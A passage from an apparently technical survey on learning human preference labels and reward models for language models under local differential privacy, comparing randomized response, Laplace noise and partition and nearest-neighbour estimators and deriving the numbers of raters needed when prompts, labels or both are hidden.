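At ε = 1 the factor is 2.2 for two responses and 6.2 for nine, because with nine responses the device sends the true favorite only about 25 percent of the time. The error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same error with nine responses as with two takes about eight times as many labels, other things being equal.

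Zhao and colleagues avoid this dilution by sending K bits instead of one name. The bit for the rater's favorite response starts as 1 and the others as 0, and each bit then goes through randomized response separately with budget ε/2. A different favorite would change only two starting bits. Each change alters the probability of any given report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they alter it by a factor of at most e^ε. The privacy guarantee therefore does not weaken as K grows.

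Zhao and colleagues' error bound for predicting the most popular of K responses depends on the number of labels divided by ln K. The required number of labels therefore grows only logarithmically with K. Compared with two responses, nine require about 3.2 times as many labels and a hundred require about 6.6 times as many. They add that the accuracy of plain randomized response falls sharply as K increases.

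That is true for long lists, but on short ones K-ary randomized response, which sends a single name, can give a more precise estimate of the share of raters who favor a given response. For a response that hardly anyone picks, the variance per report is (e^ε + K − 2)/(e^ε − 1)² with K-ary randomized response and e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) − 1)² with the bits. At ε = 1, the K-ary variance is 1.6 for four responses, 3.3 for nine and 34 for a hundred, while the variance with the bits is always 3.9. K-ary randomized response is therefore more accurate for lists as short as InstructGPT's, and the bits are more accurate from eleven responses upward. For very small ε, the two methods are equally accurate at five responses.

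Simulations by Kairouz and colleagues also show that K-ary randomized response does badly when ε is small. With six possible answers, it sometimes achieved only a tenth of the best mechanism's divergence. A better method at small ε is to sort the answers into two groups and use ordinary randomized response to report the group. But the developer must know in advance which two hypotheses to tell apart, which is difficult when learning an unknown reward.

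### Numerical ratings

Some datasets contain ratings, such as PRISM's scores from 1 to 100, instead of choices. The standard way to protect a bounded number is to add Laplace noise, a random amount w whose density is proportional to e^(−|w|/b). If ratings span a range R, setting b = R/ε gives ε-local differential privacy, because changing the true rating by at most R changes the density of any report by a factor of at most e^(R/b) = e^ε. The noise averages to zero, so the mean of the reports needs no correction. Zhao and colleagues use this mechanism for numerical labels.

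The noise is large, however, with a standard deviation of √2·R/ε, which is 140 points on PRISM's scale at ε = 1. For a binary label, Laplace noise has a variance of 2 at ε = 1, compared with 0.92 for the noise from randomized response.

A rating can also be sent as a single bit. Duchi and colleagues describe a sampling strategy for vectors that, for a single number, amounts to rounding it at random to one end of its range and then applying randomized response. A score of 80 would be rounded to 100 with probability 79/99 and to 1 otherwise, which leaves the average unchanged. After the correction, the standard deviation of a report at ε = 1 is at most 107 points, including the differences between raters. This is lower than with Laplace noise, but at larger ε the rounding adds more error than it avoids.

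*Regression with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the possible values into bins, chooses one number to represent each bin, and applies K-ary randomized response to the bins. If the overall distribution of labels is known, the best choice of bins achieves the lowest expected error between the report and the true label of any ε-private mechanism, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding those bins. If the distribution is unknown, the method uses part of the privacy budget to estimate it, but this procedure requires one party to hold all the raw labels. A developer whose raters don't trust anyone with their labels would need to get the distribution elsewhere, perhaps from older public ratings.

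They tested the method on 1.7 million purchases from the advertising company Criteo. The private label was the purchase amount, capped at 400 euros. At ε = 1, the mean squared error between reports and true amounts was about 10,000 with bins and 36,000 with Laplace noise. Models trained on those reports had test errors of about 9,700 and 13,800, compared with 4,300 without privacy.

These results are weaker evidence about learning preferences than they seem. At ε = 0.05, the binned reports had an error of 11,335, hardly more than at ε = 1. The mechanism was probably sending nearly the same middling amount for everyone, which keeps the error of each report low but gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism typically introduces bias. Averaging over many raters removes Laplace noise but not bias, so a developer with enough ratings of similar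 items will usually do better with an unbiased method, even though each report is much further from the truth.

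## Learning when both prompt and label are hidden

Flipping the label is not enough for a rater who also wants to hide the prompt they typed. The binned estimator requires the cell each label belongs to, but under full LDP the rater can't reveal the cell, because it would show the developer roughly what the prompt was about.

### A noisy report on every cell

Berrett, Györfi and Walk (2020), in *Strongly universally consistent nonparametric regression and classification with privatised data*, avoid this problem by having every rater report on every cell. For each of the K cells, the rater's device computes two numbers. The first, the membership, is 1 if the item lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. The second, the label product, is the membership times the label, so it is 1 only if the item lies in the cell and the rater preferred the second response. The device adds independent Laplace noise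 to all 2K numbers before sending them.

Adding Laplace noise with variance 32/ε² to each number is enough for full LDP. The noise has scale b = 4/ε, so changing one number by 1 changes the density of the report by a factor of at most e^(ε/4). If the rater had seen a different item and given a different answer, at most two memberships and two label products would change, each by 1. Together, these four changes alter the density by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound doesn't depend on K, so the guarantee is the same for any number of cells.

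At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7, while the numbers underneath are all 0 or 1, so one report reveals very little. Averages over many raters are more useful. Let M_j be the average reported membership for cell j, and L_j the average reported label product. As n grows, M_j approaches the share of items that lie in the cell, and L_j approaches that share times the average preference probability there. The collector divides one by the other:

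η̂_j = L_j / M_j.

If M_j falls below a small threshold, the collector sets the estimate to 0, because dividing by a number close to 0 could produce almost any answer.

Berrett and colleagues prove that if the cells shrink slowly enough, the error of this partition estimator converges to zero for every distribution of items and labels, even when η is not smooth. Preferences can therefore always be learned with the items hidden, but it may take an enormous number of raters.

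### Why the error falls more slowly

Suppose the items spread evenly, so that each cell holds a share 1/K of them. Averaging over n raters leaves noise of variance 32/(nε²) in both L_j and M_j. Call these two errors u and v. When they are small,

η̂_j = (η/K + u)/(1/K + v) ≈ η + K(u − ηv),

so the privacy noise gives the estimate a variance of about

32(1 + η²) · K²/(nε²).

Without privacy, the variance would be η(1 − η)K/n, which grows with K rather than K². Privacy adds the extra factor of K because only about n/K raters have an item in any given cell, but all n add noise to that cell's averages. Doubling the number of cells therefore halves the signal in each one without reducing the noise.

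Hiding the prompt as well as the label greatly increases the number of raters needed, even in a small problem. Suppose there are ten cells, raters split evenly, and the target standard error is 0.05 in each cell. This requires 1,000 raters without privacy, about 4,700 with public items and randomized response at ε = 1, and about 1.6 million with the partition estimator at the same ε.

The Laplace noise accounts for much of that last figure. Györfi and Kroll conjecture that a method based on randomized response would achieve the same rate, and a short calculation supports the conjecture for binary labels. Each rater treats the combinations of cell and label as 2K possible answers and sends 2K bits, each through randomized response with budget ε/2, as in the method for choosing a favorite among several responses. The variance is still of order K²/(nε²), but the constant is about 20 times smaller,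 and the number of raters needed falls to about 80,000, which is still 17 times as many as with public items.

The collector can reduce the noise by using fewer, wider cells, at the price of more bias. With cells of side h there are K = h^(−d) of them, so

mean squared error ≲ h^(2β) + 1/(nε²h^(2d)).

Setting the two terms equal gives h = (nε²)^(−1/(2β+2d)), and therefore

mean squared error ≈ (nε²)^(−β/(β+d)).

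The exponent β/(β+d) equals 2β/(2β+2d), which is the non-private exponent with 2d in place of d, so hiding the items has the same effect on the exponent as doubling the dimension. Zhao and colleagues show that when the item is public and only the label is hidden, the exponent keeps its non-private value, 2β/(2β+d). The table gives the consequences for β = 1.

| d | Exponent without privacy | Exponent under full LDP | Raters needed to halve the error, without privacy | Raters needed to halve the error, full LDP |
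|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2.8 times as many | 4 times as many |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 5 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 11 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 64 times | 2,048 times |

In ten dimensions with a million raters and ε = 1, the formula gives an error of about 0.29, ignoring constants. Guessing η = 1/2 for every item requires no data and has a squared error of at most 0.25. The best cell width is about 0.53, so the collector could barely divide each coordinate in two, which would still produce about a thousand cells for every rater to report on.

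The full upper bound that Györfi and Kroll state has a second term:

mean squared error ≲ max{n^(−2β/(2β+d)), (nε²)^(−β/(β+d))}.

The added term is the non-private error, which remains no matter how large ε is. It exceeds the other term only when ε is above roughly n^(d/(4β+2d)). For β = d = 1, this threshold is about 3 with a thousand raters and 10 with a million, and values of ε that large give raters little protection.

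### Cells that contain few items

So far, every cell has held an equal share of the items. Real prompts are less evenly spread, since a developer may receive thousands of requests for help with an email for each question about a rare disease. If a cell holds a tenth of an equal share, the privacy noise in its estimate has a hundred times the variance. The collector also can't be sure which cells are nearly empty, because the memberships are noisy.

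Berrett and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their rate calculation by assuming that the density of the items stays above some positive constant. For β = 1 they obtained an error of order log n/n^(1/(d+1)), which matches the formula above apart from the logarithm. They speculated that without the density assumption the error of any estimate could fall arbitrarily slowly.

Their proof relies on the strong density assumption, which requires every cell that can contain an item to hold at least a fixed fraction of its fair share. Györfi and Kroll point out that a density above a positive constant doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the items are spread evenly between 0 and 0.501, a cell from 0.5 to 0.6 holds only 1 percent as many items as the cell from 0.4 to 0.5. So whether the assumption holds depends partly on where the collector draws the cell boundaries.

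Györfi and Kroll also show that the original estimator can fail badly when the assumption doesn't hold. In their example, every rater gives the same answer, there is no privacy noise, and the density of the items falls to zero in proportion to x at one end of the interval. The estimator treats the thinly populated cells as empty and sets them to 0. Its error then falls no faster than 1/log n, a bound that only halves when the number of raters grows from a thousand to a million.

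Their remedy is to act as if a quarter of the items came from a uniform distribution. The collector replaces M_j by

(3/4) · M_j + 1/(4K),

discards a cell only if this number is below 1/(8K), and limits the final estimate to the range of possible answers. Apart from noise, the new denominator is always at least twice the threshold, so the collector rarely discards a cell, and it never multiplies the noise by more than 8K. Györfi and Kroll conclude that the rate (nε²)^(−β/(β+d)) holds for every bounded distribution of items, which would refute the conjecture.

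The formula in their preprint has a flaw, however, because it changes the denominator without adjusting the numerator. For a cell that holds a share p of the items, the estimate tends to

η · p/(3p/4 + 1/(4K))

even with unlimited raters, and this equals η only if p is exactly 1/K. A cell with twice its fair share gets an estimate 14 percent too high, and a cell with half its fair share gets one 20 percent too low. For unevenly spread items, the proof therefore doesn't establish the rate.

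The conjecture is false all the same, and a simpler argument shows it. Keep the original ratio L_j/M_j and limit it to the range from 0 to 1. In a cell with share p, the privacy noise adds a squared error of order 1/(nε²p²) at most, and the limits ensure that it never adds more than 1. The cell counts toward the overall error in proportion to p, so it contributes at most p, and also at most order 1/(nε²p). Whatever p is, the smaller of these two is at most of order 1/√(nε²). All K cells together then contribute at most order K/√(nε²), and balancing this against h^(2β) gives

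mean squared error ≲ (nε²)^(−β/(2β+d))

for any distribution of items in the unit cube. When β = d = 1, the error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) under the strong density assumption. A collector who used wider cells where items are scarce could probably recover most of that difference. Rare topics make full LDP more expensive, but they can't bring learning to a halt.

### Why no other mechanism does better

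Györfi and Kroll prove a lower bound that covers every mechanism satisfying full LDP, so a cleverer report cannot avoid the factor of K². Their proof is for a numerical response with uniform noise, but the same steps work for preference labels.

The hard case is nearly the same as without privacy. The function η is 1/2 apart from bumps of height about h^β, but each of the K = h^(−d) cells now either has a bump or has none, which gives 2^K candidate functions. The items follow the uniform distribution, and the collector may know this, which matters when the pool of prompts is public.

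Assouad's lemma, a standard result, reduces estimating η to deciding separately whether each of the K bumps is present. If the reports leave a substantial chance of error in every decision, the mean squared error is at least of order h^(2β), the square of a bump's height.

It remains to find how small h must be for the reports to leave that much doubt. Consider two candidates that differ in a single bump. They lead to different data only if the rater's item lands in that cell, which has probability h^d, and even then the chance of a 1 differs only by about h^β. The total variation distance between them is therefore at most of order h^(d+β). Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, extend their privacy inequality to whole sequences of reports, and it bounds the divergence between n reports under the two candidates by

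4n(e^ε − 1)² · TV², which is of order n(e^ε − 1)² · h^(2d+2β).

This stays below a constant if h is about (n(e^ε − 1)²)^(−1/(2β+2d)). At that width the collector can't answer the questions reliably, so the error of any method is at least of order

(n(e^ε − 1)²)^(−β/(β+d)).

For ε up to 1, (e^ε − 1)² is between ε² and 3ε², so the lower bound matches the partition estimator's rate up to a constant. But at ε = 5, ε² is 25 and (e^ε − 1)² is about 21,700, so for budgets this large the two bounds don't determine how much accuracy a better mechanism could gain.

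The calculation also shows that the slowdown under full LDP comes from squaring the chance that a label lands in the right cell. Without privacy, one label contributes a divergence of order h^d · h^(2β), which is that chance times the square of the bump's height. Under full LDP, h^d becomes h^(2d). A label from the right cell is rare in both cases, but the collector can recognize it only when the item is visible.

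*Geometrizing Rates of Convergence under Local Differential Privacy Constraints* (Rohde and Steinberger, 2018) finds the same pattern across a wide class of problems of estimating a single number. Total variation distance determines the private rate and Hellinger distance determines the non-private rate, so the private rate is never slower than the square root of the non-private rate. Learning a whole function is a different problem, but the exponents are consistent with this bound. For β = 1, the full-LDP exponent is 75 percent of the non-private exponent in one dimension and 55 percent in ten, and the ratio approaches the square-root limit of 50 percent as d grows.

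The lower bound holds even when each rater's randomizer depends on all earlier reports, so questioning raters in sequence can't achieve a faster rate. The collector could use early reports to learn roughly where the items lie and then design later reports around the crowded cells, but this could only improve the constant. The partition estimator is much easier to run because no rater has to wait for anyone else.

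Györfi and Kroll leave open whether the same lower bound holds when responses contain no noise, so that everyone who sees an item gives the same number. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because a bump would then change every response in its cell. The total variation distance would be about h^d instead of h^(d+β), and the same steps would give only the weaker bound (nε²)^(−β/d). The question hardly arises for binary labels, because if all raters agreed on every item, η could only be 0 or 1, and a smooth function on the cube with only those values must be constant. It matters for numerical ratings on which raters nearly agree, such as scores for factual accuracy, where faster learning might be possible.

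Later work supports the main rate. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds for regression with bounded responses. When each person contributes one data point, both bounds contain the exponent β/(β+d) and the non-private term. The bounds match up to logarithmic factors for small ε.

These formulas give N_full, the number of raters needed under full LDP for a mean squared error of τ. Under the strong density assumption and for ε up to 1, it is of order

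N_full ≈ τ^(−(β+d)/β)/ε².

This is larger than the non-private number by a factor of order τ^(−d/(2β))/ε². For β = 1 and d = 2, the factor is about 100/ε² at τ = 0.01 and 1,000/ε² at τ = 0.001. Hiding the items therefore raises the number by a larger factor when the developer asks for more accuracy.

It may also be harder for the developer to know how accurate the model is, because the best cell width depends on β, which is not known in advance. *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Nonparametric Density Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) studies the related problem of estimating a probability density. Ideally, error bounds would be valid for all densities of smoothness r but become as narrow as possible when the density has a higher smoothness s. Without privacy this can work only if s is at most 2r, and under local differential privacy only if s is at most 4r/3. If something similar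 holds for regression, a developer using full LDP would often have to report wide error bounds even when the estimate was good.

### Predicting which response a rater will choose

A developer may only need to choose between two responses, which requires knowing whether η is above or below 1/2, but not its exact value. This is a classification problem, and it is easier than estimating η. Berrett and Butucea (2019), in *Classification under local differential privacy*, study it with a similar scheme. Half of the raters send noisy memberships and the other half send noisy label products. The collector predicts the second response wherever the average label product exceeds half the average membership. This rule uses no division, so a nearly empty cell can't produce an extreme estimate.

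Berrett and colleagues simplify the rule further by coding the labels as −1 and +1. The sign of the average label product then shows which response the majority prefers, and raters don't have to send memberships.

How easy classification is depends on how often raters are almost evenly split. Berrett and Butucea describe this with a margin condition, which requires the probability that η(X) lies within t of 1/2, without equaling it, to be at most a constant times t^γ. A larger γ means fewer close calls. They measure error by the excess risk, the additional probability of a wrong prediction compared with someone who knows η exactly. Under the strong density assumption, with βγ ≤ d and ε ≤ 1, the best possible excess risk is of order

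(nε²)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)),

compared with n^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) without privacy. Again 2d takes the place of d. With β = γ = 1 and d = 2, a thousand times as many raters reduce the excess risk by a factor of about 32 without privacy, but only by a factor of 10 when both item and label are hidden.

A larger γ improves both rates, but the private exponent is always (2β+d)/(2β+2d) times the non-private one, the same ratio as for estimating η itself. Clear majorities therefore make preferences easier to predict without reducing the relative slowdown from hiding the items.

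## Learning when only the label is hidden

If the item is public, the collector already knows which cell it lies in, so the rater's device doesn't have to report on every cell. It only randomizes the label and sends one bit. The noise in a cell's average then comes only from raters whose items fall in that cell, which is enough to change how fast the error falls. Zhao and colleagues proved that when only the label is hidden, the error rate has the same exponent as with no privacy.

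### Noise from one cell's raters only

Suppose again that each of K cells holds an equal share of the items, so a cell receives about n/K reports. After the correction for flipping, a report has variance of at most 1/(4·tanh²(ε/2)), which is about 1/ε² for small ε. The average in the cell therefore has variance of about

K/(nε²).

Under full LDP the variance was of order K²/(nε²), because all n raters added noise to an average that concerned only n/K of them. With cells of side h there are K = h^(−d) of them, so

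mean squared error ≲ h^(2β) + 1/(nε²h^d).

Setting the two terms equal gives h = (nε²)^(−1/(2β+d)), and therefore

mean squared error ≈ (nε²)^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This is the non-private rate with nε² labels instead of n. The formula holds for ε up to 1. For larger ε, Zhao and colleagues replace ε² with 1, because a protected label is never more informative than an unprotected one. Randomized response multiplies the number of labels a developer needs by 1/tanh²(ε/2) in the worst case, which is 4.7 at ε = 1. This factor does not depend on the dimension or the target accuracy.

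An uneven spread of items increases the error much less than under full LDP. Zhao and colleagues assume that the density of the items stays above a positive constant, though they mention that this could be relaxed. For cell averages, a short calculation shows the assumption isn't needed. A cell that holds a share p of the items receives about np reports, so its estimate has variance of about 1/(npε²). The overall error weights the cell by p, so the cell contributes about 1/(nε²), whatever p is. A cell so small that it may receive no reports has p below about 1/n, so it hardly affects the overall error. All K cells together therefore contribute about K/(nε²) for any distribution of items in the unit cube. Estimates are still less accurate for rare topics than for common ones, but a cell with a tenth of an equal share has ten times the variance, compared with a hundred times when the items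 are hidden.

### Averaging the nearest reports

Zhao and colleagues prove their upper bound with an estimator that uses no cells. They assume that every label lies between −T and T. Each rater adds Laplace noise of scale 2T/ε to the label and sends the result, Z. To estimate η at an item x, the collector finds the k raters whose items are closest to x and averages their reports:

η̂(x) = (1/k) · (sum of Z over the k nearest items).

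This works only because the collector can see the items and measure the distances between them.

The variance of the average comes from the labels and the noise, and is at most about T²(1 + 8/ε²)/k. The bias depends on how far away the k neighbors are. A ball that catches k of n items has a radius of about (k/n)^(1/d), so the squared bias is of order (k/n)^(2β/d). For ε up to 1, the best compromise is

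k ≈ n^(2β/(2β+d)) · ε^(−2d/(2β+d)),

which gives the same rate as the cells. With a million labels, β = 1 and d = 4, the formula sets k at about 100 when ε = 1 and about 2,200 when ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy forces the collector to average over a wider neighborhood, which brings in less similar items.

Randomized response is a better choice than Laplace noise for preference labels. At ε = 1, the developer needs about half as many raters to get the same variance, although the exponent in the error rate doesn't change.

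Public items also make the estimator easier to tune. The best k depends on β, which the collector doesn't know, but the collector can choose k after the reports arrive. For example, it can compute estimates from half of the reports with several values of k and keep the one that best predicts the corrected labels in the other half. Randomization inflates the measured error of every candidate by the same amount on average, so it doesn't favor any of them. Under full LDP, the collector must fix the partition estimator's cells before anyone reports, and merging cells afterwards adds their noise together.

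### A matching lower bound

No mechanism that satisfies label LDP can improve on this rate. Zhao and colleagues prove this by constructing a hard case in which every cell has a bump of height about h^β, either up or down. The labels in this case are binary, so the proof covers preference labels directly.

Consider two candidates for η that differ in a single bump. If a rater's item lies outside that cell, the report has the same distribution under both candidates. If the item lies inside, the label's distribution differs by about h^β in total variation, and the inequality of Duchi and colleagues limits the report's divergence to about (e^ε − 1)² · h^(2β). An item lands in the cell with probability of about h^d, so the total divergence of n reports is at most of order

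n(e^ε − 1)² · h^(2β+d).

Under full LDP the last factor was h^(2β+2d), because the inequality squared the small probability of landing in the cell. When the item is public, the inequality applies to each item separately and the results are then averaged over items, so this probability enters only once.

A report also can't reveal more than the true label does, and the true label's divergence inside the cell is at most about 3h^(2β). The factor (e^ε − 1)² therefore stops mattering once it exceeds 3. Choosing h so that the total divergence stays below a constant leaves the collector unable to find the direction of many bumps, and the resulting error is at least of order

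(n · min{ε², 1})^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant for every ε, whereas the known bounds for full LDP leave a gap when ε is large.

### How many raters public items save

Inverting the rate gives the number of raters needed for a mean squared error of τ. For ε up to 1,

N_label ≈ τ^(−(2β+d)/(2β))/ε².

Dividing the corresponding number under full LDP by this one gives

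N_full/N_label ≈ τ^(−d/(2β)).

The privacy budget cancels out of the ratio, which grows without limit as τ shrinks. To reach an error of τ, the collector needs cells with sides of about τ^(1/(2β)), and about τ^(−d/(2β)) of them fill the cube. Hiding the items therefore multiplies the number of raters needed by roughly the number of cells. This saving is specific to the local model, since Zhao and colleagues show that public items save only a constant factor when the collector is trusted.

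The table shows this for β = 1, d = 4 and ε = 1, with every constant set to 1, so the entries are only orders of magnitude.

| Target mean squared error | Labels needed, public items | Labels needed, hidden items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10³ | 10⁵ | 10² |
| 0.01 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| 0.001 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ |

A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the preference probability, which is usually enough to tell a 70 percent majority from an even split. Reaching that error with public items takes about a million labels. That is about 15 times as many judgments as PRISM-X collected, but the operator of a popular chatbot could gather them. With hidden items it takes about ten billion labels, and since each rater gives one label, that would require more raters than there are people alive.

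With a million labels, the squared error is about 0.01 when the items are public and 0.063 when they are hidden. A squared error of 0.063 means a typical error of 0.25, so the model could easily mistake a 70 percent majority for a minority.

The true constants would change these figures, but probably not in favor of hiding the items. In the earlier example with ten cells, hiding the items multiplied the number of raters needed by 17 rather than 10, even with the better mechanism.

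Even with public items, the amount of data needed rises steeply as d grows (the curse of dimensionality). With d = 20 and everything else unchanged, an error of 0.01 takes about 10²² labels with public items and 10⁴² with hidden ones. A million labels would give errors of 0.28 and 0.52 respectively, both worse than guessing η = 1/2 for every item. Dropping privacy would hardly help, because the non-private rate also requires about 10²² labels.

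Making the items public doubles the number of dimensions a developer can use without slowing the rate at which error falls. The exponent under label LDP with 2d dimensions equals the exponent under full LDP with d dimensions, so a developer who could describe each hidden item with two numbers can describe each public item with four. This is a real gain for small models of preferences, but it makes no practical difference for an embedding with thousands of coordinates.

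### Predicting the majority's choice

Predicting which response most raters prefer is even simpler when the items are public. In each cell, the collector predicts the response chosen in more reports. It doesn't have to correct the reports, because flipping moves the share of 1s toward one half but never past it.

Under the same margin condition as before, in which a larger γ means fewer near-ties, Zhao and colleagues prove that for ε up to 1 the best possible excess risk for two responses is of order

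(nε²)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)).

This again has the non-private exponent. The exponent comes from the cells where η is within about h^β of 1/2, which is where the collector makes most of its errors. The margin condition limits such cells to a share of about h^(βγ) of the items, and a wrong prediction there raises the probability of error by at most about h^β. The product is h^(β(1+γ)), with the same h as for estimating η.

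A large γ would make the dimension matter much less, but γ can't always be large for preference data. Raters should split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses to the same prompt. More generally, items are near-ties wherever a smooth η is close to crossing 1/2. If β = 1 and such items are about as common as others, γ can't exceed 1. The exponent is then at most 1/11 for d = 20, the same as for estimating η itself.

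### Labels that can be arbitrarily large

The error rate keeps its non-private exponent only because labels are bounded. Suppose raters instead reported how much they would pay to receive one response rather than the other. Most would name small sums, but the sums would have no upper limit. Laplace noise has to be large enough to hide any possible change in a label, so no finite amount is enough when labels are unbounded.

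Zhao and colleagues deal with this by clipping. Each device moves a label outside the range from −T to T to the nearer end, and then adds Laplace noise of scale 2T/ε. A small T distorts the large labels, and a large T adds more noise. If the labels have a bounded p-th moment, which means that the average of |y|^p is at most some constant, the clipping adds a squared bias of order T^(−2(p−1)), and the noise adds a variance of order T²/(kε²). With the best T and k, the error is of order

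(nε²)^(−2β(p−1)/(2pβ+d(p−1))) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first exponent is smaller than the non-private one for every finite p. When p = 2, β = 1 and d = 4, it is 1/4 rather than 1/3, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁸ labels instead of 10⁶. Tails this heavy wouldn't change the exponent without privacy.

A lower bound shows that no private mechanism can avoid this loss. The proof uses a case where nearly every label is 0 and a few are T or −T, with T growing with n. Everything the collector wants to learn is in those rare large labels. Without privacy the collector can read them directly, but a private mechanism must make each one look almost the same as a 0.

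Binary preference labels can't have heavy tails because each label is 0 or 1. T therefore stays fixed, no clipping is necessary, and all moments are bounded. As p grows, the formula approaches the rate for bounded labels. Ratings from 1 to 100 are also bounded, although their wider range requires more noise. The loss would affect developers who learned from open-ended quantities, such as how long a user reads a response or how much a customer spends.

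### From preference probabilities to rewards

A reward model needs more than η. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), and its slope with respect to η is

1/(η(1 − η)).

The slope is 4 at η = 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, so the same error in η changes the estimated reward difference much more when raters nearly agree. Estimating 0.55 when the true probability is 0.5 makes the reward difference too large by 0.2, while estimating 0.95 when it is 0.9 makes it too large by 0.75. An estimate of 1, which a cell average can easily produce, implies an infinite reward difference.

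Privacy makes this worse. The table shows roughly how many labels on similar items a developer needs to estimate a reward difference with a standard error of 0.2.

| Preference probability | Reward difference | Labels needed without privacy | Labels needed at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 470 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 280 | 3,100 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2,500 | 237,000 |

Without privacy, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the odds. A fixed privacy budget makes it grow roughly with the square of the odds, because the noise from flipping labels stays the same while the signal shrinks.

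Wu and colleagues fit the reward directly, without estimating η, using a likelihood that accounts for the flipping. When the class of rewards is bounded, this avoids infinite estimates, but it can't recover information that the flipping has destroyed. At ε = 1, 72.8 percent of reports favor the higher-reward response when the reward difference is 5, and 73.1 percent do when it is 10. Telling these apart takes very many raters.

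Theorists usually assume that the problem is limited. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and B. Their error bound contains the factor e^B for data collected in advance and e^(2B) for a system that gathers new comparisons as it learns. Since the odds can be as high as e^B, the table suggests that e^(2B) is the safer guide when the privacy budget is fixed. Sun and colleagues face a related difficulty without privacy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities is infinite if the estimate assigns zero probability to a choice that raters sometimes make, so they cap the log-ratio inside it at a constant.

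How much this matters depends on what the reward model is used for. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and the ranking is the same whether 97 or 99 percent of raters prefer the better one. But the size of the reward matters when a training method weighs a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

### Fewer dimensions through reward differences

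The rates so far hold for any η that is a smooth function of the whole item. The Bradley–Terry model requires η to depend only on the reward difference r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀).

Suppose an embedding represents each prompt-response pair with m numbers. An item then has d = 2m numbers, but the unknown function r takes only m numbers as input. Learning η should therefore be about as hard as a regression problem in m dimensions.

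A theorem of this kind exists without privacy. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, study comparisons between objects such as tennis players. Each player's score is the sum of a lasting strength and a smooth function of m features that change from match to match, such as age. With a neural network as the estimator, the mean squared error of the smooth function after n comparisons is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

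n^(−2β/(2β+m)) + (number of players)/n.

The first term depends on the features of one player, not two, and matches the best rate for regression in m dimensions. The second term is the error from learning the players' individual strengths. It would make the bound useless for language models, where the players are responses and most appear in only one comparison, so there are about twice as many players as comparisons. A reward model therefore has to leave out the individual strengths and rely on the smooth function alone.

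No published theorem appears to give the corresponding minimax rate for smooth rewards under label LDP. Cho and Sun prove a private lower bound for rewards that are linear in the embedding. Wu and colleagues protect only the labels and allow much more general rewards, but they bound the trained language model's performance and don't work out the Hölder-smooth case.

Their bound nevertheless gives a partial answer. It measures the size of a class of rewards by its covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class to within a tolerance u. For smooth functions of m variables, a standard result puts the logarithm of this number at about u^(−m/β). For ε up to 1 and apart from constants, Wu and colleagues bound the squared error of the reward by

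(u^(−m/β)/n + u)/ε².

The best u gives n^(−β/(β+m))/ε². The exponent of n is the same as for an item with 2m unrelated numbers, and the dependence on ε is worse, so the bound shows no benefit from the difference form. The reason may lie in the proof, since approximating a function to within u normally adds only u² to the squared error, whatever the privacy budget. With u² in place of u/ε², the rate would be

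(nε²)^(−2β/(2β+m)).

This is probably the minimax rate for η when rewards are bounded, but that is an inference, not a theorem. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues seems to carry over if the bumps are in r instead of η. A comparison then gives information about a bump only if one of its two responses lands in the bump's cell, which happens with probability about 2h^m. The remaining steps are the same. For the upper bound, least squares over a finite set of candidate rewards should work because the corrected labels are bounded and unbiased.

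If the inference is right, the developer needs far fewer labels. In the worked example with β = 1, suppose the four numbers that describe an item consist of two for each response together with its prompt. An error of 0.01 then takes about 10⁴ labels instead of 10⁶. With 20 numbers, ten for each response and its prompt, the requirement falls from 10²² labels to 10¹², which is still far too many. The reduction is smaller if the two descriptions share numbers. If two numbers describe the prompt and one describes each response, the dimension falls only from four to three, and the developer needs about 10⁵ labels.

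The difference form may also reduce the data needed when the items are hidden, so it doesn't necessarily increase the ratio N_full/N_label. It also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the developer gets only the slower rate in d dimensions.

### How realistic the smoothness assumption is

All the rates here depend on the assumption that items close together in the embedding have similar preference probabilities. But two answers to an arithmetic problem may differ in one digit, and two pieces of medical advice may differ only in the word "not", yet almost all raters would prefer the correct one. If the embedding places such responses close together, η changes abruptly, so β is small or the constant C is large. An embedding that separates them makes η smoother, so smoothness depends on both the embedding and the raters.

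Recent theory for neural reward models assumes that rewards are smooth. Luo and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward for each possible response is a bounded Hölder smooth function, and that the set of responses is fixed, with enough comparisons among them to connect them all. A fixed set suits a system that chooses among a few actions, but a language model can write an enormous number of responses, and raters compare most of them only once.

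The experiments test the theory on simulated rewards. With ten-dimensional inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, networks of many widths and depths came close to the lowest regret, the reward lost by acting on the model's top choice. This suggests that a developer doesn't need to know β to choose a network. But the simulated reward was a sine wave applied to a single weighted sum of the ten transformed inputs, so it varied in only one direction, which is much easier to learn than a reward that varies in ten.

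The 2026 ranking theorem does not assume a fixed set of responses, but it requires the features of the compared objects to be independent and to spread over the whole feature space. Two responses to the same prompt have related embeddings, so they are not independent. The theorem also describes the network that maximizes the likelihood, and Luo, Fang and colleagues point out that ordinary training may find only a local optimum.

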